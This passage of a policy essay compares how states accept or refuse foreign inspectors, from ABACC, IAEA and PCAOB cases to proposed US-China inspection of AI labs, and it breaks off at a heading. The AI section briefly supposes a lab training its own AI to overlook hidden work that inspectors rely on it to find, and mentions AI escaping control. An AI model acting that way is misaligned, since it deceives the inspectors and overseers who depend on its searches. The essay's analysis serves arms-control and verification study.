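Brazil's best-known inspection dispute was about what inspectors could see. In 2004 it refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges, which it had surrounded with panels, at a new enrichment plant in Resende. Brazil said it was protecting technology it had developed itself. Later that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, while the centrifuges themselves stayed largely covered.

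Hiding the centrifuges behind panels restricted what inspectors of any nationality could see, but did not exclude particular inspectors. It suggests how a host can admit a rival's experts to a sensitive plant. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves and check the pipes for changes that would allow higher enrichment, all without learning how the centrifuge works. The host then has less reason to reject the inspector who would understand the centrifuge best. The drawback is that inspectors must infer more from what they can measure, and a badly placed panel could hide a connection they need to see.

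### What made mutual acceptance possible

Civilian rule clearly helped, although relations had begun to improve before it. The generals signed the 1980 agreement, but the visits to enrichment plants and the inspections came only under elected presidents. Brazil's civilian leaders also managed to open military sites. ABACC inspected one of Brazil's centrifuge plants on a Navy base, sometimes without notice. Marzo said this caused many practical difficulties because of military secrecy and the other installations on the base.

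The visits of 1987 and 1988 probably mattered as much as the change of government. Each side saw the other's most worrying plant and learned that showing its own did no serious harm. Trial inspections then gave officials some practice before the treaty bound them. Other rivals could copy this sequence and would lose little by trying.

Other conditions would be harder to reproduce. The two programmes were similar in scale, so each country revealed about as much as it learned. They were also small, and Marzo stressed that the two countries had more research facilities than commercial plants. Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, while Brazil used centrifuges, but neither country had a large lead that the other might close by sending engineers to visit. Most importantly, neither had nuclear weapons, so an inspector could see everything relevant to the treaty without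 learning where a warhead was or how to destroy it.

Rivals can accept each other's inspectors without having small nuclear programmes or friendly relations. Washington and Moscow did so, although they had far more to hide than Brazil and Argentina. But their inspectors mostly counted finished missiles under close escort, whereas ABACC sends engineers into working plants that resemble their own, where they may understand a great deal from a brief look.

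## Inspectors the United States and China have accepted or refused

The United States and China have never had an arrangement like Brazil and Argentina's. The best evidence of how they treat foreign inspectors comes from American statutes and from a dispute over inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies that sell shares in New York. In that dispute, China refused American inspectors for more than a decade and then let them in.

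### American law on individual inspectors

In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. One section, now in the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, covers how the President decides whether to object to an OPCW inspector. He must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the inspector has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has committed an act that would be a felony under U.S. law, or would endanger U.S. national security or "economic well-being" by joining an inspection team.

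The President can also object for reasons other than the three Congress listed, because Congress did not limit him to those and the Convention lets any member reject an inspector without explanation. The three listed grounds are much looser than START I's. Under START I, believing that any one of the three applied would not have been enough by itself. The President can object to someone he believes committed a felony even if that person was never charged or convicted, and even if the act was legal where it happened. The economic well-being ground would presumably cover an engineer who might take an American company's methods home to a competitor, which could describe almost any competent inspector from a country with a chemical industry.

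No court may review an objection. If the President objected to an inspector after confusing her with someone of the same name, the inspector could not sue to correct the mistake, though the OPCW could ask the government to reconsider. Congress amended the section in 2000 and 2001 but did not change the objection clause, and a copy on CustomsMobile from May 2026 still includes it.

The law on IAEA inspectors leaves the President less discretion. Since December 2006 it has barred nationals of countries listed as supporters of terrorism, and the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* still contained the ban in November 2025. The ban has no exceptions, even for an Iranian scientist who had worked in Vienna for 20 years, whom a government bound only by the Additional Protocol could choose to accept.

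The ban could put the United States in breach of the Protocol by accident. If the IAEA proposed an Iranian inspector and the State Department did not object within three months, she would count as accepted under the Protocol, and the United States would have to give her a visa. The statute would still bar her from entering the country to inspect.

China has never been on the terrorism list, so this ban does not affect Chinese inspectors. The United States can still object to them individually, whether they work for the IAEA or the OPCW.

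### Supervision at American sites

The United States closely supervises the inspectors it admits. An FBI agent accompanies every OPCW team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Congress barred staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the teams, presumably so that companies would not fear fines for unrelated violations.

*IAEA inspections*, part of the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for IAEA visits to American nuclear sites. A site has one hour to telephone the NRC about a visitor's IAEA credentials, and must turn away anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed. An NRC employee then acts as the escort that American law requires.

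The Commerce Department hosts many of the visits to other places under the Additional Protocol. Its notice to the company gives the inspectors' names and titles, according to the eCFR's *COMPLEMENTARY ACCESS*. If the company does not consent within four hours, the department seeks a warrant. The rules give the company no right to object to a particular inspector. It could withhold consent because of one, but the warrant would presumably admit the same team.

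During the visit, American officials can cover equipment and have sensitive papers removed from the offices. Inspectors need the officials' consent to take away a document, photograph or sample, and the lead official's approval to see pricing, personnel and most research records. These controls apply to inspectors of every nationality.

### Chinese and American nationals as international inspectors

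No public record seems to show whether a Chinese national has inspected an American site for the OPCW or the IAEA, or whether an American has inspected a Chinese one. There is also no public record of either government objecting to an inspector from the other country. Citizens of both countries are eligible to be inspectors because both countries belong to both organisations.

The IAEA has limited reason to visit either country, since both are recognised nuclear-weapon states. The OPCW has had much more to do in both. Its inspectors monitor the destruction of chemical shells that Japan abandoned in China, and they monitored the American chemical weapons stockpile until its destruction in 2023.

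American companies learn the names of IAEA inspectors before some visits, and a company that objected to a Chinese inspector could have complained to Congress or a newspaper. No such complaint is known, which suggests that Chinese inspectors have either caused little trouble or rarely come. The lack of complaints is almost no evidence about objections made earlier, because the companies would probably not hear about them.

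### A decade without audit inspections

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's work papers, which record what the auditor checked and how, and interview the people who did the work. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its inspections in China resemble party-on-party inspection, except that only the American side inspects.

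In 2009 China issued a rule that foreign securities regulators could not inspect Chinese auditors without its approval. The next year the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the four largest international accounting firms, and China refused, according to Clifford Chance's *SEC RELEASES A PROVISIONAL LIST OF COMPANIES* (2022). In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the affiliates with breaking the law by withholding documents. The affiliates later settled, but the inspections did not begin.

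The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a pilot inspection programme in 2016. The pilot soon stalled because the PCAOB judged that it was not getting enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

Much of the dispute between the PCAOB and China was about who would see work papers first. Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the PCAOB's finding that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing work papers before its inspectors could have them. Other countries had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. It complained that China would not complete or carry out such an agreement.

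The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years running that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections of the company's auditor. In the meantime, the company had to disclose, among other things, any government ownership and any Communist Party officials on its board, according to the Act's text on GovInfo.

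The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021. It said that fifteen audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had recently signed reports for 191 public companies. The trading bans were due to start in 2024, and a bill in Congress would have brought them forward to 2023.

### Who would choose and who would see

China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. The Congressional Research Service found that the two sides described the terms differently. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued on the day of the signing, gives the American version. The last column of the table gives the PCAOB's account of what happened that autumn.

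| | American description | Chinese description | First inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB alone | "Thorough communications" between the two sides about plans | The PCAOB chose and informed China after the signing |
| Work papers | The PCAOB sees everything, with nothing blacked out | Chinese officials obtain the papers and hand them over | The PCAOB saw everything it asked for |
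| Copies | The PCAOB keeps what it needs | Chinese data laws apply | China transferred two batches on time |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to audit staff | Chinese officials take part | China arranged every interview the PCAOB requested |
| Place | Not among the three main terms | Hong Kong | Hong Kong |

The two descriptions could both be true, because the PCAOB could choose an audit by itself and then rely on Chinese officials to bring the files. For particularly sensitive material, the agreement had a "view only" procedure, which let inspectors read a document in full but restricted copying, so China could limit what they took away.

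The presence of Chinese officials at interviews is more troubling, because an accountant might be less frank about a state-owned client while an official is listening. The PCAOB reported that it had direct access to everyone it wanted to interview, but it did not address this possibility when it announced the results.

Neither side described a Chinese right to approve or reject individual PCAOB inspectors. The unpublished text might contain one, but the public argument was over firms, papers and witnesses, and the inspectors' identities do not seem to have come up. China had less need to choose the inspectors if its own officials handled the papers and attended the interviews. Working in Hong Kong also kept the inspectors out of the mainland.

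### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong between September and November 2022. According to the PCAOB (2022), the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer. With twice the people working for nine weeks instead of six, the inspection took about three times the normal effort.

The inspectors chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They began with five audits and later added three, one of them because of information a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The additions were a useful test of the agreement because China could not have prepared for all eight audits when it signed. Eight is a small number compared with the 191 companies in the PCAOB's earlier count.

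The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from 15 December says the sample came from the kinds of audits China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. The Congressional Research Service had reported in September that companies managed by the central government were not in the first batch. Both statements could be true if the state-owned companies belonged to provincial governments or were added later. The PCAOB did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive the audit papers were.

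The PCAOB also tested its access through investigations of suspected violations. It opened three in March 2022, and China began helping it obtain documents in April, four months before the agreement. On 22 August, PCAOB staff gave the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses they wanted to question. The witnesses appeared as requested, and the questioning finished on schedule on 11 November.

On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections. Erica Williams, then its chair, said there had been "no loopholes and no exceptions". Congress shortened the timetable for trading bans later that month anyway, which left China less time if it blocked inspections again.

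### What the inspections found

Seven of the eight audits had what the PCAOB called unacceptable rates of deficiencies, as Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week. An audit can be deficient because the auditor did too little to check the company's accounts, even if those accounts were accurate.

The PCAOB looks for risky audits, and it cautioned in its report on KPMG Huazhen that its selection was not necessarily representative (PCAOB 2023), so the results do not show that seven in eight Chinese audits were poor. Williams had also said that the preliminary findings were similar to those from first inspections in other countries. The results are better evidence about access, because inspectors who saw only harmless papers would probably have found fewer faults.

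The PCAOB published its first reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023. It later fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. China had thus agreed to inspections that could lead to American penalties.

A second round began in Hong Kong in June 2023. About a dozen companies were on the list, including the ride-hailing company Didi and the games company NetEase, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Taipei Times (2023).

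### Access in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, on Williams's last day as chair, the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner over their audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that she credited the case to the PCAOB's access to Chinese auditors. In December 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding in effect against any country.

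American officials nevertheless grew less sure that the access was complete. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access to Chinese companies' auditors was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. Atkins did not announce a specific violation.

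That October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the organisation. He watched PCAOB inspectors at work in Shanghai and met China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing on 14 October, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement.

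The Shanghai inspections suggest that China had relaxed its insistence on Hong Kong. Inspecting in Shanghai gives China another way to interfere, because American inspectors need permission to enter the mainland. There is no public sign that it has refused any of them.

### Why China changed its position

China most likely signed the agreement because its companies risked losing their American listings. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2022 that about 200 Chinese companies, worth around $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges. China had resisted a decade of requests and the SEC's legal action against the accounting firms, but it signed 20 months after the law passed, while there was still time to prevent the first trading bans. Williams gave the law full credit. She had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her view.

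The law also defined failure more clearly than the IAEA's rule on "repeated refusal" does. The PCAOB could make an adverse finding if it could not choose which audits to inspect, see complete audit papers or question the staff. It had to reconsider at least once a year, and enough adverse findings in a row would lead to a trading ban without another vote. China could therefore predict fairly well what would happen if it kept refusing, which an IAEA member cannot.

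This kind of pressure works only while China values American listings, and the Congressional Research Service noted that China was already encouraging companies to list at home. An American organisation judges whether China is complying, which makes a threat easier to carry out than it would be in a body where China had a vote. But China would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement for inspections of its military or most advanced technology.

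### Export checks at Chinese companies

The US Commerce Department sends officials to Chinese companies to check that they are using controlled American goods as they promised. A 2004 understanding with China's commerce ministry governs these end-use checks. The ministry helps arrange the visits and its officials attend, so China can delay a check without objecting to the American official assigned to it.

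In October 2022 the department set a deadline for foreign governments that prevented checks. After 60 days of delay, it could put the company concerned on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which generally requires exporters to get a licence. That December it took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

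As with the audits, the penalty falls on companies that may be willing to admit inspectors but whose government does not allow it, so they have a reason to lobby for the visit. The penalty would not give that incentive to a state laboratory that does not need American goods or investors.

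## How refusals reduce inspection capacity: the cases compared

In January 2007 Iran barred 38 nuclear inspectors it had previously accepted, and the IAEA said it still had enough people to do its work. Syria refused one chemical weapons expert in 2021, and at least 30 months passed between full rounds of consultations. The damage evidently depends less on how many people a government refuses than on what those people knew and how easily the inspectorate could replace them.

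### The rules side by side

The table below compares six sets of rules. The only one not yet described is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. It has never come into force, so nobody has tried its rules in a real inspection. They closely resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with two useful changes. First, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to carry it out, a government must issue an inspector's visa within 48 hours of the application or as soon as the team lands, which leaves a consulate little time to stall. Second, if a government objects to an inspector it had already accepted, the organisation must tell the government that nominated her, which would make a quiet refusal more awkward.

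| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | START I | UNSCOM in Iraq | ABACC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of inspectors | Agency staff | OPCW staff | Nominees of member states, and staff | Citizens of the other side | Mostly experts lent by governments | Nationals of the other country |
| Grounds for objection | Any | Any | Any | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of inspection rules; any for proposed resident monitors | None | Apparently any, through the joint Commission |
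| Deadline, and effect of silence | 30 days, no designation; with an Additional Protocol, three months, acceptance | 30 days, acceptance | 30 days, acceptance | 20 days, apparently no acceptance | No such step | None known |
| Removal once an inspection is announced | Possible | Barred | Barred | Possible on the listed grounds | No right to remove | No known right |
| Minimum number to accept | None | A "sufficient" number | A "sufficient" number | None | All | None known |
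| Remedy | Referral to the Board | Referral to the Executive Council | Referral to the Executive Council | Talks, or objections in return | Security Council action | Refusal in return |
| What happened | Iran removed just over 50 accepted inspectors and turned down ten proposed ones; the Board asked it to reverse the latest removals | Syria kept out one expert by withholding a visa | Not in force | No known refusal of a named inspector | Iraq expelled the Americans, who returned after 23 days without inspections | No known refusal |

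The last row does not follow neatly from the others. Argentina and Brazil seem to have had wide freedom to reject each other's inspectors, but there is no known dispute between them over it. Iraq expelled the American inspectors even though it had no right to reject any. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of any one rule from the cases' other differences.

### What an inspectorate loses

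Having fewer people is usually the least serious loss, because an inspector whom one government refuses can still work everywhere else. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the IAEA counted 2,195 inspections and about 13,600 days in the field, including travel and rest. Spread over the roughly 275 inspectors it had a few years later, that is about 50 days each. If one country refused eight inspectors who would otherwise have spent all their field time there, the agency would need about 400 days from other inspectors, but the eight would be free to work that many days in other countries. The exchange would require rescheduling and retraining, which is roughly what the IAEA complained of in 2007.

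Rare skills are harder to replace, and a long list of accepted inspectors can hide their loss. Iran still accepted 120 inspectors in late 2023, according to Iran International, but Grossi's complaint was about the loss of enrichment experts. He called their knowledge "unique", which was probably an exaggeration, since about two-thirds of the core group kept their designations and some of them must have understood centrifuges too. Even so, the remaining specialists had to cover the same plants with less help, and the agency had fewer replacements when one of them was ill or left.

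An inspectorate can hire technical skill, but not knowledge of a particular state. The IAEA can recruit a centrifuge engineer from industry, but nobody outside its own staff will remember what an Iranian plant manager said two years ago. The Syrian case suggests that this knowledge takes years to build. The OPCW held 24 rounds of consultations with Syria between 2014 and February 2021, or about three and a half a year. At that rate, a newcomer would need almost six years to match the lead expert's 20 visits, assuming that most of those visits were for these rounds, and most OPCW professionals must leave after seven years. A government could therefore keep the inspectorate inexperienced by removing just one expert every few years.

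Finding a replacement takes time, which adds to each of these losses. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a government has 30 days to respond to each name. If it rejects four candidates in succession, each on the last day, and the agency proposes the next one immediately, the place stays empty for about four months. Under an Additional Protocol, it has three months for each name, so four rejections could take a year. Tacit acceptance protects the agency from a government that does not answer, but the longer deadline lets a government that intends to refuse delay for longer. The agency can avoid most of this delay by proposing several people at once, unless only a few have the skill it needs.

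The waits in Iraq and Syria had another cause. UNSCOM and the OPCW could both have sent substitutes fairly quickly, but chose not to because they did not want the state to decide who inspected it. In both cases, the refusal itself removed only a small part of the inspectorate's capacity, and the rest went unused because the inspectorate declined to send substitutes.

### An invented example

This invented example shows how a small refusal can halve an inspectorate's useful capacity. Suppose an organisation has 60 inspectors, nine of whom have a rare skill. Each team needs two of these specialists, so the organisation can field four teams with one specialist to spare. A state then refuses two nationalities. The five inspectors who hold them are all specialists, so only four specialists remain, enough for two teams.

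| | Inspectors | Specialists | Possible teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any refusal | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| State refuses five specialists | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| State refuses one specialist and four others | 55 | 8 | 4 |

The list shrinks by 8%, from 60 to 55, but the number of teams falls by half. In the last row, the state still refuses five people, but only one of them is a specialist. The organisation loses its spare specialist but can field as many teams as before. An outsider who knew only the change in the list's size could not tell these two refusals apart.

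If a state refused five names out of 60 at random, there would be an 84% chance that it removed no more than one specialist, which would leave the number of teams unchanged. The chance that all five were specialists would be about 1 in 43,000. A state that refuses inspectors by nationality can remove many specialists without meaning to if only a few countries have the relevant industry. Nationals of those countries will hold most of the skill, so a government that refused them only out of anger at their countries would still remove the specialists.

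Something like this may have happened in Iran. If the reported figures are right, Iran removed eight of about 128 accepted inspectors, about 24 of whom belonged to the core group. A random choice of eight would have included one or two core members, but Iran seems to have removed about eight. The removals were therefore very likely related to experience. Iran may not have been targeting experts, though, because refusing French and German nationals could have had the same effect.

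The harm also depends on how many teams the organisation needs at once. If it never sends more than two teams to that state at the same time, the refusal does no harm until a specialist leaves. The organisation then has three specialists, enough for only one team.

### Fear of removal

Refusals might also weaken the work of the inspectors a state still accepts. An inspector who has seen a colleague lose designation over an unwelcome finding may word later findings more gently. No published source seems to document a case of this. Roger Richter's 1981 testimony about Iraq comes closest, but he gave no example of anyone who had changed a report.

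There is better evidence that inspectors have had reason to worry, since Iran removed two of them over a report in 2010. But the penalty is limited. An IAEA inspector whom Iran rejects keeps her job and can work in other countries, and the Director General, not she, signs the report. The threat is probably most serious for inspectors who have built their careers on knowing one country, and these are the inspectors the agency most needs to keep.

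American and Soviet inspectors had less to fear from reporting honestly. Their own governments wanted them to find violations, and START I did not list an unwelcome finding as grounds for objecting to an inspector.

A researcher could look for the effect by counting the questions an inspection team raised in the year before a colleague's removal and in the year after, then comparing the change with that for teams in other countries. The IAEA would have to do this itself or give a researcher access to its files, because safeguards agreements require it to keep what inspectors learn confidential. Even then, a drop in questions might mean that the removed inspector had been the one who knew what to ask.

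### What the Uppsala data cover

The largest collection of evidence on who inspects whom is a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in it and found that 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, or 95%, used the parties' own inspectors. Just over half of the multilateral mechanisms also relied on the parties, while 26% used a body that the treaty had set up and 21% used an existing one.

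Institutional bodies carry out only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 "challenge" verifications, in which one party questions another's compliance. If each of the 13 is a separate mechanism, challenges make up about 43% of the institutional mechanisms and 5% of those in which parties verify each other. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries.

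The United States and the Soviet Union relied on each other's nationals even though they were adversaries. They may have had less need for a special challenge procedure because START I already gave each side a yearly allowance of short-notice inspections and let it name most sites after its team had landed. Each side could therefore visit a suspicious base without accusing the other. A treaty with nearly 200 members cannot give each one such an allowance, so it uses a separate challenge procedure instead.

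The data describe what treaties provide for, not whether those provisions worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an elaborate procedure for challenge inspections, but no member seems ever to have used it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked from the same 99 mechanisms, argue that states do not make formal challenges when a great power backs the violator. Syria, which Russia defended in the Security Council, fits that pattern. Even a well-staffed team of challenge inspectors adds nothing if no government is willing to request an inspection.

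The 99 mechanisms come from 31 treaties according to Chennery and colleagues, and from 33 according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A third analysis of the same database, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, also gives 31. One group may have counted a protocol or a follow-up agreement separately. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms.

A more serious limitation is that none of these analyses compares governments' rights to refuse inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* scores the strength of verification on six features, including depth of access and inspectors' independence, but the host's power to veto inspectors is not one of them. A treaty could therefore score well even if the host could reject every specialist. The data show that institutional inspectorates, in which colleagues can replace a refused inspector, are common in multilateral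 treaties, but not how often such replacements occur.

Two other findings bear on how much a refusal reduces inspection capacity. Chennery and colleagues report that institutional inspectors more often get access to a whole area, while party-on-party inspectors get closer access to particular items. An inspector searching a whole area has to decide where to look, so her experience probably matters more than that of an inspector counting missiles. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the party-on-party rate. Cameras and seals keep working when a state refuses an inspector, though someone must eventually service them.

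### Where the rules mattered and where politics did

Iraq offers the best test of the rules because the same government faced two sets of them. Its safeguards agreement let it refuse inspectors without giving a reason, and before 1981 it very probably accepted only a few nationalities. No one is known to have complained to the Board. UNSCOM's terms gave Iraq no right to refuse inspectors. When Iraq demanded in 1997 that the American inspectors leave, the Security Council condemned it within two weeks, and the Americans were back in Baghdad within four.

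Iraq also faced sanctions and the threat of air strikes in 1997, so the rules alone do not explain the outcome, but they did settle whether Iraq was in breach. The IAEA's members had no such clarity in 2023. Iran had removed inspectors in a way that Grossi called formally permitted, and the Board took almost nine months to ask it to reconsider. The permitted grounds for objection therefore seem to be the most important difference in the table. A government that must give an acceptable reason cannot remove an inspector because of her nationality without openly breaking its agreement.

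The rule against removing inspectors from an announced team probably matters too, but only against last-minute objections. Tacit acceptance did not stop Iran from cancelling an inspector's designation in 2019. No known dispute has tested the duty to accept a sufficient number of inspectors, and in the invented example a state could argue that 55 out of 60 was enough.

Rules also influence how a government keeps inspectors out. Iran used its right to object to inspectors. The Security Council had ordered Syria to accept the OPCW's personnel, but Syria withheld a visa. Russia had very limited grounds for rejecting American inspectors, and it closed its bases to all of them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*, the United States declared Russia in breach on 31 January 2023, three weeks before Putin suspended Russia's participation. A stricter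 rule on objections may push a determined government into a cruder form of obstruction, which stops more inspections but is easier to recognise as a violation.

Politics explains the timing of refusals better than the legal right to refuse does. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, but its known refusals began in 2006, and the largest followed a UN resolution that year and Western pressure at the IAEA's Board in 2023. Many other states have the same right and do not seem to have caused comparable trouble. The IAEA's report for 2018 has a chapter on difficulties in applying safeguards, with sections on small states' agreements, national accounting systems and security, but none on refused inspectors. The agency may prefer to deal with refusals privately, but it would have been hard to leave them out if they had been hampering its work in many countries.

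Changes of government and outbreaks of war had larger effects than any rule on designation. Syria began admitting OPCW experts freely after Assad fled, although the Convention had not changed. Iran kept all inspectors out of the enrichment sites hit in the June 2025 attacks, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported that November, so even a full list of designated centrifuge experts would not have gained access.

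Better rules might still have made a difference in September 2023, when Iran and the IAEA were cooperating on routine inspections. If Iran's agreement had required cause for removing an inspector, Iran could not lawfully have removed French and German inspectors over what their governments said in Vienna. Iran might have removed them anyway, or delayed their visas. But the Board could have treated the first removal as a violation, without having to decide how many refusals counted as "repeated" or prove that the inspections had suffered.

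## Would the United States and China admit each other's nationals to AI labs?

The United States and China have no public agreement to allow inspectors in AI labs, and neither government seems to have proposed one. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed that each country send inspectors into the other's leading labs. They think inspections could begin as soon as the two leaders wanted them. Washington and Moscow used this kind of party-on-party inspection for missiles, but here the inspectors would enter private companies whose most valuable secrets are ideas and computer files.

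### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States.

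Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

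Testing is the closest the talks have come to verification. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but the exchange would not let either check that the other had run the tests, or had run them on the model it released.

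Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese account says Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention inspectors or any other way of checking (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

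Inspectors also need a rule to enforce, and the two countries have not agreed to limit AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That month, China's foreign ministry dismissed a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

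### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose using human inspectors to monitor an AI slowdown once both governments want one. They call this whole-lab inspection. They were responding to people who say that such a deal must wait for new technology, because neither country would accept monitoring that exposed its secrets and the methods that protect secrets are still easy to cheat.

Inspectors would work on site beside a lab's employees and could examine its hardware and question its staff. They would have read-only access to all of the lab's code, internal messages, work logs and records of computing use, but could not start computing jobs. Most of these records already exist, since AI companies log their experiments and, according to the proposal, often record employees' screens and keystrokes.

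If the two countries banned AI systems from designing their own successors without human direction, an inspector might start with the week's largest computing jobs, read what researchers had written about any that looked suspicious, and then ask them what the jobs were for. No inspector could read all of a large company's messages, so Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI systems search the records first. They would accept either the company's own AI or a trusted outside one, but a lab that wanted to hide something could train its own AI to overlook it.

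Inspectors could not inspect a lab they did not know about. IAEA inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where part of the secret weapons programme was next to the buildings they visited. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by counting chips. Few companies make advanced chips, so auditors could compare production and sales records with the computing power each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. This would be harder in China if the country relied on its own chipmakers, because its government controls their records. Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably many years behind.

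The proposal does not say who would choose the inspectors or whether a host could reject one. It suggests that if a government refused all access, the other side could respond with export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of chip suppliers. Those responses would be far too severe for an objection to one inspector, so an agreement would need something milder.

### Shared danger and equal exchange

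The argument for whole-lab inspection begins with the claim that advanced AI threatens both countries wherever it is built, because mass unemployment, terrorists with new weapons and AI systems that escape control would cross borders. If so, each government has a selfish reason to check that the other is being careful.

According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which relied on a CNN report, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The mistake could have hurt both countries, but a lab inspector would not have prevented it, because it came from how an analyst used a finished product. An incident channel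 would be more useful in such a case.

Both governments have also blamed the danger mainly on each other. In June, Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In November, he said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese experts quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) argued that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't are both trying to contain China.

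A government that mostly fears losing a race would like to see inside its rival's labs, but the same fear would make it very reluctant to open its own. Singer thinks China's attitude may change if its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. For now, Choussat and Khoja are probably right that many of the risks are shared, but too optimistic about how soon the two governments will treat them as shared.

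Reciprocity is supposed to make the exchange acceptable. Each country would open its labs because the other did, and would hesitate to expel the other's inspectors for fear of losing its own, a fear that long restrained Washington and Moscow.

Even on equal terms, Chinese inspectors would learn more than American ones if American labs know more, and the imbalance would depend on the size of the American lead. Huxiu cites a Stanford report in which the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a public ranking based on users' preferences. With that gap, users would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time, which is close to parity. But the ranking leaves out unreleased models and doesn't measure which country can train a good model more cheaply.

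The companies would have to cooperate too. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms declined even to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Beijing could presumably order the same firms to admit inspectors, much as it let American inspectors see Chinese companies' audit papers after refusing for a decade.

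### Secrets that leak anyway

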